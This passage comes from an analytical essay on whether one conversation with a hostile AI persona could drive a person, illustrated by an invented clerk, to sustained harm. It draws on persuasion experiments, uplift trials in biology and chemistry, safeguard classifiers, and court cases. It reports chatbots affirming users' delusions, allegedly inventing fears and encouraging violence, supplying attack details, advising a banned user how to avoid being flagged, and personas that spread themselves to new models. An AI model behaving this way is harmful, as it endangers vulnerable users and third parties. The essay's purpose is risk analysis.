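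Money the clerk has already spent could also keep him going. Suppose he pays $400 for printed stationery and a rented mailbox in the first week. By the third month he may have lost much of his enthusiasm, but stopping would mean admitting that he had wasted the money. Sheeran and Webb observe that people persist with hopeless projects to protect their self-image, which would apply here. A £1 bonus is too small to test this, and the participants never had to add money to rescue what they had already given.

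A public commitment can put a person in contact with others. Everyone who signed a petition in the experiments also agreed to receive emails from the campaign group, so the group could keep persuading them after the AI had stopped. A hostile persona might do something similar by sending the clerk to a forum for people with grievances against hospitals. Sympathetic members could encourage him after the AI no longer did, though someone there might also tell him to stop.

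However, people seem reluctant to say in public what an AI has persuaded them to believe. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. With Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, belief rose by 16 to 23 points. The share of participants who said they would post in favour of the theory rose by only about 4 to 9 percentage points, and none of these rises was statistically significant. This makes it less likely that public commitment sustains a false belief. The clerk's campaign is secret, though, so embarrassment may do little to restrain him.

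### Bringing the persona back

A saved text could renew the persona's influence as well as preserve its plan. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez describes users who shared guides that people without technical skills could follow to make such texts, called "spores". When users moved a persona to another company's model, the persona often seemed to have suggested the move, and most large models could keep a persona going once it existed.

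Memory features could do some of this automatically. ChatGPT gained the ability to remember past chats on 10 April 2025, and some users said this helped their personas develop. But the number of cases had already jumped at the start of April, so Lopez thinks a model update on 27 March is the more likely cause. Memory may have helped more to keep these relationships going than to start them.

A stored note that the clerk dislikes his former managers probably wouldn't bring the hostile persona back, because it gives the model facts about him but little evidence of how the persona spoke. A saved transcript of the whole evening would give it far more of that evidence. But the clerk would have to choose to use the transcript, and he might be less inclined to once his enthusiasm had faded. If he brings the persona back at all, he will probably do it in the first few weeks.

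We don't know how much a second conversation would add. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. If each new conversation only restored the original effect, which then faded as before, one conversation a month would keep it above roughly 40% of its original strength. The harm would then depend on a series of conversations, but the first would have supplied the means of starting the others.

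Lopez's evidence that personas can keep people working for months is still mostly observational. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that the persona began to organise a project in about 30% of cases. Those cases include only people who already had one of these personas, so the figure doesn't show how often this happens among ordinary users. *Persona Parasitology* derives predictions from the comparison with parasites, but nobody appears to have tested Lopez's claims experimentally.

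One commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggested a less sinister explanation for the projects, which is that users believed their personas were sentient and in trouble, and helped because of misguided altruism. If so, the users' own sense of duty may have kept the projects going as much as anything the personas wrote. The clerk has no such duty to his persona, but he might bring it back because he found it useful to have something that always took his side.

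### Whether an ordinary conversation undoes it

The experiments on promoting conspiracy theories also tested whether a correction would undo the effect. In the first, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on average. Costello and colleagues then told participants that the AI had misled them, and had another copy of the model rebut its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. With the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points, then fell by 15.4 after the correction. One participant's confidence that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after the correction.

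Beliefs that an AI has just created can evidently be quite easy to correct. But these corrections came immediately, from a model that had been told exactly which claims to correct, and the participants knew they had been deceived. None of this applies to the clerk the next morning. He asks for help with a job application, and nothing in that request would prompt the model to mention falsified records or forged letters.

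If he did bring up the managers later, an AI might still change his mind. The 2024 experiments on conspiracy beliefs worked even on people who already held those beliefs firmly. In the 2026 experiments, people trusted AI more after a model had misled them, and those who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. A correction from an AI might therefore work unusually well on someone whom an AI had persuaded.

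The effect might also reach beliefs the person didn't mention. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), researchers had an AI argue against conspiracy theories in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. In some analyses but not all, people who had talked with the AI were less likely to believe other conspiracy theories one to two months later.

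However, the models in these experiments had instructions to argue against the belief. An ordinary assistant might go along with the clerk, as ChatGPT mostly did with people in the lottery experiment. The clerk might also tell it only part of the story, for example by just asking how long a licensing board takes to reply. Even if a correction convinced him the records were genuine, he would still have lost his job and could still want to send the accusation.

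### People who act before it fades

The follow-ups measure averages, which can hide very different reactions. If 14% of an effect remains after ten months, everyone may have kept about a seventh of it, or one person in seven may have kept all of it while the others kept none. The second possibility is more worrying because a few people would still be as convinced as they were right after the conversation. In the first conspiracy experiment, belief rose by an average of 13.6 points, but 7% of the people the AI tried to convince moved by at least 40 points. Because participants were corrected immediately afterward, it is unknown whether those people would have kept their new beliefs longer than the rest.

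A person could also act within a few days, before the influence fades. If one person in 100,000 did so, an experiment with 6,923 participants would have about a 93% chance of including no such person. The average effect in that experiment could fall to zero by the following summer without providing any evidence about people who act quickly.

An early act can lead to sustained harm. If the clerk sends his first complaint on the second day, the board's questions may arrive several weeks later. Most of the persona's influence will have gone by then, but fear of being caught could make him continue.

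## How far can a person get with knowledge or a plan from one conversation?

When the licensing board writes back, the clerk still has his calendar and whatever the persona taught him about complaints and hospital letters. A chat can easily convey facts and plans, but it is a poor way to learn skills that usually take practice.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) studied this difference among nuclear weapons designers. Their definition, quoted in Physics Today, is that knowledge is explicit if people can put it into words or symbols and store it in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, so people mostly get it by doing the work or learning from someone who does. The clerk can read what a letter from the hospital should contain, but making one that fools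 a suspicious reader takes practice.

A plan is also explicit, but unlike a fact, it can suit one person and be useless to another. The calendar, for example, suits the clerk.

### Tacit knowledge in weapons programmes

People with no experience can get surprisingly far on paper. Nautilus describes an experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, which picked three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. They designed an atomic bomb using only unclassified sources, though they didn't have to build it.

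Building a nuclear bomb was hard even for people with much better information. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in a CIA journal in 2013, Dennis recounts that when the Livermore laboratory opened in 1952, its designers had access to everything the older laboratory at Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests still failed, one so badly that it left the test tower standing. Trying new designs and materials had made their work harder, but they also lacked experience. The Soviet Union had American plans from a spy and still took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the original American project. Pakistan reportedly received blueprints and bomb fuel from China in 1982, and Dennis thinks this barely sped up its programme.

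Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on. It could stop a lone person whose enthusiasm is fading, because he may give up after a few weeks of failure, while a government can put up with years of it.

Biological weapons programmes had similar trouble. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, found that even in the American and Soviet programmes, success depended not only on having the right information and expertise but also on how managers organised the work and how people worked together. She found the same constraints in smaller programmes, including that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, calls the sect's biological weapons programme the most extensive so far by a non-state group. Secrecy added to the difficulty, because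 people hiding their work can't freely share what they learn. In a later book, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that specialised knowledge matters especially in this field because living organisms behave unpredictably.

None of those programmes had AI models to consult. In a podcast summarised by George Mason University (2024), Ouagrham-Gormley said that AI doesn't remove the barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. This may become less true over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that once worked only if a laboratory had a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built much of that skill into machines that laboratories now buy. A person could therefore come to need less skill even if AI models got no better at teaching it.

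### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

Uplift is how much AI help increases a person's chance of completing a task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the largest and longest randomised trial of uplift for novices in a physical biology laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with at most two weeks' experience of the main laboratory techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biology or a related science. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using only harmless materials.

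All the participants could use the internet, including YouTube. The 77 in the AI group could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned them to groups. The participants had no procedure to follow and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

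The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Far fewer did so than anyone had expected.

| Share completing the three central tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
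| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the other group succeeded, so the trial is weak evidence about whether AI helps. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it, because so few people succeeded. The trial is good evidence that the AI didn't make a difficult project easy, since about 95% of the people who had it still failed.

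The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The gap was wider among people who attended nearly every session, at 79.7% to 62.5%.

Because the numbers were small, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 100 out of 1,000 novices would complete such a task using only the internet, about 142 would complete it using both the internet and AI. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true number is between 74 and 262, so AI could hinder novices or more than double the number who succeed. The researchers estimated an 85.5%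 chance that it helps.

The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is more tentative than a planned one. The figure of 1.42 applies to a typical single task. For completing all three central tasks, the same model's estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

Even the people who succeeded did only part of what a real project would involve. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, and they tested each task separately. If obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory each stopped half of the people who would otherwise succeed, a 6.6% success rate would fall to under 2%. The participants also earned an hourly wage and had no reason to hide what they were doing.

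### What one conversation would leave out

The participants could go back to the AI throughout the eight weeks. They sent it an average of 23 prompts a day, or close to 900 for someone who attended all 39 sessions. When something went wrong, they could describe the problem, upload a photograph and ask what to try next. Sixty percent of them uploaded at least one image. Someone who had a single conversation before starting would have only the instructions from that conversation if his cells died in the second week.

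This suggests that one conversation with the same models would have helped less than the trial's estimate. How much less is uncertain, because Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that people who used the AI more were more successful at growing cells. If troubleshooting was very valuable, heavy users should have done better, but people who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide the benefit.

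The AI most clearly helped people get started. The AI group began more of the tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of that group reached the step. These participants also submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. A single conversation can probably help most with getting started, because the person needs that help before anything has gone wrong. This help could also lead to more harm by getting more people to attempt a project, even if each person's chance of finishing stayed the same.

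The AI seems to have been well suited to helping with growing cells because participants could get step-by-step instructions for it. Assembling DNA required the models to analyse specific sequences and recommend specific materials, and they often got these wrong. Novices often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, or don't know what to ask next. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

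Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that seeing someone work with cells may teach more than reading about it. A person working alone can therefore still learn some of what text conveys poorly. The clerk could also learn what he needs about printing from a video, if he knew what to look for.

The models in the trial answered questions without trying to steer anyone. A hostile persona steering a user toward completing a project might bring up likely failures before the user asked and explain how to deal with them. That could replace some of the missing troubleshooting, but only for problems it predicted. It might also understate how hard the work is, which could lead more people to start but leave them badly prepared.

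### What more capable models can add

Models have advanced since the summer of 2025, so the trial is a poor guide to the most a current model could do. When Anthropic released two models in June 2026, it said in the launch post that models at this level pose a substantial risk of uplift. It uses "uplift" to mean information or advice that would help someone cause serious harm and that they couldn't have got elsewhere.

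Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same model. Fable 5 is public and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 lacks some of these and is open only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the accompanying report on safety tests, says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but that the model falls short of the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. To cross that threshold, a model would have to replace the few world-leading specialists whom even a well-funded team would otherwise need. Anthropic says it is much less clear that Mythos 5 falls short than it was for earlier models.

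These statements are compatible, because a model can speed up an expert team without replacing its most important member. We can't infer much about a novice from either. A lower threshold is more relevant to him. It covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached that threshold and applies the corresponding protections, but says it is difficult to be fully confident whether the model has reached it.

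The evidence behind these judgements includes several exercises in which people worked with the model to produce plans. In one, six teams planned how to protect rice from an invented disease. Each team paired a biologist who had a doctorate with a specialist in using AI, and three of the biologists were experts on plant disease. After 16 hours, two of the three teams without a plant disease expert had produced better and more practical plans than any team with one. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

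Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model made up for differences in specialist knowledge. But there were only six teams, so chance could have hidden a real advantage for the experts, and no teams worked without AI for comparison. The result still suggests that a model can greatly speed up planning. Sixteen hours of work could fit in a single long thread, so a person might leave one conversation with a plan that would otherwise have taken a team months. The person would still have to carry it out, which the exercise didn't test.

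In a second exercise with ten chemists who had doctorates, the seven who had the model did significantly better than the three who had only the internet. But across the chemical tests, how much the model helped people depended on how much they already knew, and some of its instructions for producing larger quantities would have needed a trained chemist to carry them out.

The model also made mistakes that would be especially bad for someone without expertise. It produced over-optimistic plans that it later had to revise, lost track of requirements in long sessions, and gave figures with the same confidence whether it had found them or made them up. Users could tell the difference only by recalculating the figures. A chemist might do that, but a novice who had ended the conversation would probably discover the error when the plan failed.

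People who already have relevant skills could therefore probably do the most with one conversation, because they can notice mistakes, fill gaps and troubleshoot on their own. They are much rarer than novices and, as Amodei observed of biological weapons, they seldom want to use their skills to cause harm. A hostile persona might, however, give them a motive.

Safeguards make this kind of help harder to get. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests, and the requests they flag go to a weaker model (The Hacker News, 2026). A persona shift in the main model wouldn't change the classifiers, so a hostile persona would still have to get its advice past them. That is harder than getting it past the trained Assistant, which the persona has already displaced. The classifiers cover only the subjects that the developer has chosen to block, which don't include forging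 letters from a hospital.

### How the obstacles differ between kinds of harm

A person who knows what to do may still need skill, materials, money, access or time to do it. These obstacles are large for biological weapons and much smaller for harmful software, because a model can write the working program itself, and the user then needs only a computer to run it.

People also discover their mistakes much faster in some kinds of work than in others. Suppose that each attempt at something has a 5% chance of working. After 60 attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Those 60 attempts would take an hour if each took a minute, as running a short program might, but more than two years if each took two weeks, as an experiment with living cells might. This assumes that the attempts are independent, and a novice who keeps making the same mistake won't improve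 his chances. But someone whose program fails usually gets an error message, which he can paste into an ordinary assistant without explaining what the program is for, so he may not need the persona's help with troubleshooting.

The Hacker News reports that Anthropic restricts these models' hacking abilities because it believes they are good enough at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that unrestricted public access would seriously help attackers. Anthropic says Fable 5 performs about as well at these tasks as the older, weaker model that responds instead when the classifiers are triggered. It also says that getting around the safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

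A harmful program could also keep running after the person who started it had lost interest. If he only had to start it once, this would not count as sustained harm, which requires a person to keep acting, but the victims might suffer for just as long. But even a program that runs perfectly can fail against a real target, because the hospital may have cancelled the clerk's password or repaired the weakness that the program needed. To carry on, he would have to find another way in, and he would start to face obstacles like those in other long projects.

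Simple violence needs little knowledge and no unusual skill. Most adults already know how to hurt someone, and they refrain mainly because they don't want to or are afraid of the consequences. Information from a chatbot therefore can't make them much more likely to hurt someone, though it could save them time or help them choose a more damaging method.

### When chatbots help with planned attacks

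The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested how readily chatbots provide this sort of information. In November and December 2025, they put 18 scenarios to ten leading chatbots and collected 720 responses, according to Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*. The scenarios resembled real types of attack, such as school shootings, assassinations and bombings of religious buildings. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the testers posed as 13-year-old boys. Their accounts were based in the United States and Ireland, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026).

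Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight of the ten chatbots gave help in more than half of their responses, including information about weapons and maps of possible targets. DeepSeek ended one reply about rifles with "Happy (and safe) shooting!" Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most requests, and Engadget adds that only Claude reliably tried to discourage the user. The testers had signalled an interest in violence, so the chatbots that helped had missed or ignored an obvious warning.

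Gizmodo found the results alarming but limited in scope and statistical rigour. If the responses were evenly divided, each chatbot gave 72, so a measured rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because several responses came from the same scenario. Small differences between chatbots therefore mean little. The companies have also released new models since the test.

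The testers measured how often chatbots helped, but not whether the help made an attack more likely to succeed, which matters more for judging what one conversation can lead to. Someone can find a map of a public building with a search engine, so a chatbot that provides the same map may add only convenience. The published summary of the test, reproduced in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, connects the findings with a school shooting in Canada, but an attacker's use of a chatbot doesn't by itself show that he needed it.

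The test also measured compliance rather than hostility, since the supposed attackers brought up violence themselves. For violence that takes little knowledge, a chatbot that argued against a user's doubts about going ahead could well be more dangerous than one that provided a map. Discouraging the user might likewise be more useful than withholding the map, although advice to be honest had no detectable effect in Leib and colleagues' dice experiment.

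The clerk's campaign takes no laboratory and little special knowledge, so he can start the next morning, and a model could write most of the letters for him. But he can't find out by trial and error what a licensing board will believe, because the board may take months to answer his first complaint and could call the police if he has made a bad mistake.

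## What recorded cases of violence show

The clerk is invented, but real people have attacked others, or allegedly tried to, after using a chatbot. In the six cases where there is some idea of how long the contact lasted, it was weeks or longer. None is a clear example of one conversation leading someone to carry out a long campaign alone.

Only the oldest of these cases has led to a conviction. On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail got into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the weeks before, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion he had created on Replika, an app that offers AI friends and partners. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. He pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years. But earlier in 2021 he had applied for jobs that would have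 brought him closer to the royal family, so Replika seems to have encouraged a plan he already had.

The other cases are more recent and much less settled. In the table, "proven" means a court accepted the fact. "Reported" means it comes from police, the company or journalists, some of whom have seen the messages. "Alleged" means it comes from a lawsuit.

| Case | Contact | Who first raised violence | What the AI supplied | What the person did |
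|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chail and Replika, 2021 | Weeks (proven) | Chail (proven) | Encouragement (proven) | Took a crossbow to Windsor Castle (proven) |
| Florida State University and ChatGPT, April 2025 | A year (reported) | The user (reported) | Information (reported), encouragement (alleged) | Killed two people and wounded six (reported; he pleads not guilty) |
| Soelberg and ChatGPT, August 2025 | Months (alleged) | Not known | Support for his delusions (reported), false fears (alleged) | Killed his mother and himself (reported) |
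| Gavalas and Gemini, autumn 2025 | Two months (alleged) | Gemini (alleged) | A false story, encouragement and instructions (alleged) | Went armed to a site near Miami airport (alleged); later died by suicide (reported) |
| Gates and ChatGPT, 2025 | Months (alleged) | Not clear | False fears, encouragement and information (alleged) | Poisoned her husband (alleged; prosecutors dropped the charge) |
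| Tumbler Ridge and ChatGPT, February 2026 | Months, on two accounts (reported) | Probably the user (reported) | Violent fantasies (alleged), advice on avoiding detection (reported) | Killed eight people and herself (reported) |

Mother Jones also lists Finland, where a pupil stabbed others at a school in 2025, among the places where people have allegedly used AI to prepare for violence.

### A false story and a false belief

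Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man whose family sued Google, may have had something like a hostile conversation, if the family's account is right. He started using Gemini in August 2025 for ordinary purposes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026). The suit says that after he switched to its voice mode, Gemini took on a persona he hadn't asked for, called him its husband and spoke as though it were influencing real events. *Google's AI chatbot convinced a man they were in love* (Angelo, 2026) adds that he allegedly came to believe he had been chosen to free a conscious superintelligence from captivity.

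On 29 September, he allegedly went, armed with knives, to a storage area near Miami International Airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot. According to the suit, Gemini had guided him toward staging a "catastrophic accident" and destroying all records and witnesses (O'Brien, 2026). No truck came. Over the next few days, Gemini allegedly gave him other assignments, describing each as part of a larger campaign. He died by suicide on 2 October.

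This would be a case of deception more than urging, since Gavalas seems to have thought he was rescuing someone. It also shows why a deceiver might need to stay in contact. If Gemini had told him the story once and then stopped replying, he could have stopped believing it when there was no truck. Instead, the persona was still there to explain what came next. The clerk would have to make up his own explanation when the board found no falsified records.

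But the two months may have been needed only to create the belief. Once Gavalas believed that a conscious being needed his help, a single set of instructions may have been enough to send him to the airport. A hostile conversation could therefore be more dangerous for someone who already has a delusion the AI can exploit, whether it came from earlier chats, a website or an illness.

One way to distinguish hostility from flattery is to look at how the model responds to hesitation, and the two sides disagree about how Gemini responded. According to the suit, Gavalas voiced doubts about ending his life and worried about his family, and Gemini continued to encourage him. Google says Gemini told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Both accounts could be partly true if Gemini broke character and then resumed the persona. The family's lawyers also argue that Google designed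 Gemini never to break character. If so, the persona was a predictable result of the design rather than a rare malfunction.

Police say that Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. His conversations with ChatGPT are partly public because he had posted several hours of videos of them. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* that in these chats ChatGPT told him he wasn't mentally ill, agreed that people were conspiring against him and said he had a divine purpose. It also affirmed his belief that his mother was monitoring him and that she and a friend had tried to poison him.

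The man's public chats contain no discussion of killing his mother or himself. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI has declined to give her estate the full history, so such a discussion could exist. But if the public chats are typical, ChatGPT could have contributed to a killing without supplying a plan or mentioning violence, and a filter that looks for questions about weapons would have missed it.

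Nobody has identified one conversation that turned him against his mother. Her estate's suit describes months of reinforcement and a man who was already mentally unstable. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that he had divorced in 2018 and struggled with alcohol. In a separate suit, his estate claims that ChatGPT convinced him his mother was trying to kill him, and that he would not have killed her without his relationship with it. OpenAI's first statement described the company's work on recognising distress and guiding people toward support, but didn't address the merits of the allegations.

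### Florida State University: the last three hours and the year before

Prosecutors accuse Phoenix Ikner, a student at Florida State University, of killing two people and trying to kill others there on 17 April 2025. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start on 8 June 2027, according to WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*. Mother Jones obtained his ChatGPT history of more than 6,600 messages from the previous 12 months. Its reporter read everything Ikner wrote and the relevant replies, so this is the best-documented of the recent cases.

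Ikner asked his most tactical questions on the morning of the shooting, when he used ChatGPT for nearly three hours. He asked eight questions about firearms and 11 about mass shootings, and he also asked when the student union was busiest. ChatGPT answered in detail each time and encouraged him to keep chatting. The attack began about three minutes after his last question, which was about one of his guns.

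The shooting probably would have happened without that session. He already had the guns, and as a student at the university he could have found out for himself when the union was busy. The last gun he asked about failed, and he used another. The answers may have affected how he carried out the attack and how many people he hurt, but the messages aren't enough to tell what he would have done without them.

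The year before the shooting is a better place to look for the origins of Ikner's intention. About 12 months before the shooting, he asked ChatGPT whether the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing would have been justified if the bomber "was right". ChatGPT replied that such an attack was never acceptable, and Ikner answered that he thought political violence was justified. Three months before the shooting, he described himself as an "incel", a term for men who feel shut out of romantic relationships. He wrote repeatedly about loneliness and suicide. One month before the shooting, he imagined a deliberate, deadly car crash and asked about earlier massacres.

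ChatGPT's replies were inconsistent. It responded to his despair with sympathy, suggested crisis hotlines and other support, and offered to pray with him on the last night. But it also described how destructive the car crash could be and wrote a violent sexual fantasy at his request. One victim's widow alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT "inflamed and encouraged" his delusions (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*). OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual answers and did not encourage harmful activity.

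These messages are weak evidence that ChatGPT formed his intention. In the earliest exchange about violence that Mother Jones describes, he was already defending violence against ChatGPT's objection. Over a year, ChatGPT mostly took his questions at face value, which could have made violence seem more normal to him. He could also have become steadily more determined regardless of what ChatGPT wrote. Nobody can observe what he would have done without it.

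In the messages Mother Jones describes, ChatGPT never suggests the attack. A hostile persona that appeared in the last three hours would have been talking to a man who had weapons and seemed to have made up his mind, so it could have done little except improve his tactics. A single hostile reply might have mattered more a year earlier, when he was asking whether a bombing could be justified, but he would then have had a year to change his mind.

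The suggestions to seek help didn't stop him either. But a person who took such advice and gave up on an attack probably wouldn't appear in the news.

### Coming back to the chatbot

Closing the attacker's ChatGPT account did not prevent the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI closed Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 because of violent content. In February 2026, the 18-year-old killed her mother, her half-brother and six people at a school, and then herself. By then she had a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack.

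Closing the account meant the model could no longer draw on her first set of conversations, but she was still interested in violence and knew how to open another account. This supports the argument that a person can supply the memory and opportunity that a model lacks. It is weaker evidence that someone will carry on alone, because she returned to ChatGPT. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*, citing Mother Jones, reports that ChatGPT then advised her on how to avoid being flagged again. There is no public evidence that ChatGPT gave her the idea of an attack.

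About a dozen OpenAI employees suggested reporting her activity to the police, according to McHugh's essay *When The AI Says To Kill* (Noema, August 2026). OpenAI decided that the messages did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April 2026. The company says it has since improved how it assesses threats and detects people who return after a ban. Those measures could help with someone who keeps going back to a chatbot, but not with someone who has only one conversation.

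The North Carolina case, if the allegations are true, involved the most prolonged harm. James Gates sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his estranged wife poison his drinks over several months of 2025. CBS News' *Man sues OpenAI, alleges ChatGPT aided wife in murder plot against him* reports that she allegedly had hundreds of conversations with it that summer and autumn, on subjects including her work and her marriage. Gates alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her, invented new reasons for her to fear him and supplied practical details. *ChatGPT Murder Plot* (Berg, 2026) reports that it allegedly fuelled delusions that he was abusive and planned to leave her with nothing.

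Inventing reasons to fear someone would be closer to steering than to flattery. But Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* reports that authorities charged the wife with attempted murder in October 2025 and dropped the charge the following April for lack of evidence, so it is uncertain whether she poisoned him. OpenAI says it banned her and gave information to the police.

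Even by the suit's account, she did not spend months following a plan from a single conversation. She could go back with each new question or fear, which makes her more like the novices in the laboratory trial than the clerk.

### Whether a neutral answer is advice

Brown argues in the Reason magazine article *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* that neutral answers to questions are not advice or recommendations. A person might ask how a gun works out of curiosity, or about school shootings because they are afraid of one. Brown adds that all the information was easy to find elsewhere, and that a motivated criminal won't give up because a chatbot refuses to answer.

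She also says Ikner might have asked about guns, busy times and past shootings on separate occasions, which would have made the connection hard to notice. In the messages Mother Jones obtained, he asked about all three on the same morning, which weakens this part of her argument. An innocent explanation is much harder to find for the whole series than for any single question. The timing matters to whether OpenAI should have noticed, but it doesn't show whether the answers helped him kill anyone.

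The argument that the information was available elsewhere is stronger, at least for Ikner, because nothing ChatGPT reportedly told him required rare expertise. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports authorities' claims that ChatGPT told him about suitable times, places and weapons, and about what attracts media attention.

But Brown's argument doesn't extend easily to Soelberg or Gavalas. In those two cases, the AI allegedly supplied a belief about the user's own life, which neither man could have looked up. A search engine might have shown Soelberg how surveillance devices work, but it wouldn't have told him every evening that his mother was watching him.

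Written information can help a novice commit a serious crime. McHugh describes James Perry, who had never killed anyone before he murdered three people in 1993. He followed at least 20 instructions from a book presented as a manual for contract killers. A single conversation could presumably equip someone at least as well as the book did, so this case is better evidence for the possibility than any of the chatbot cases. However, the father of one of the victims had hired Perry, which gave him his reason to kill. The clerk already has a reason, but no one is paying him or expecting results.

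McHugh also asks whether chatbots can coerce people as well as inform them. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for several of the families, tells her that chatbots validate and intensify what people say until those people do things they otherwise wouldn't have done. Adam Kunz, who studies cults and coercion, replies that coercion in law requires intent, which he thinks AI can't have, at least for now. These positions are compatible because Kunz is describing a legal category, while Edelson is mainly making a claim about cause and effect.

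### What the courts have decided

The courts have not yet decided that causal claim. Their rulings have mostly been about whether the lawsuits can continue and what the public can see.

The earliest important ruling came in a case about a 14-year-old who died by suicide after using Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, including wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). McHugh reports that the judge rejected the company's free-speech defence. The constitutional scholar Eugene Volokh had supported that defence, arguing that the First Amendment protects people's right to receive information as well as share it. McHugh also reports that the company agreed in January 2026 to settle several lawsuits.

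Judge Richard Seeborg ruled on 13 April 2026 that the federal suit by Soelberg's estate could go ahead alongside the state suit by his mother's estate. Seeborg noted that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused the mother's death isn't necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's. Evidence that a chatbot worsened someone's despair doesn't show that it turned him against another person, so we can learn only a limited amount about the clerk from suicides.

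Google asked a judge in May 2026 to dismiss the Gavalas suit. It argues that the family's complaints about Gemini's design are really about what Gemini wrote, which would raise difficult free-speech questions (motion summarised in MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide*, 2026).

OpenAI has made similar arguments about the Florida shooting. It says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October 2026, it asked a federal court to dismiss three suits. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports the company's argument that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product. A week earlier, the widow of one victim had told the court that free speech doesn't shield the company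 (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

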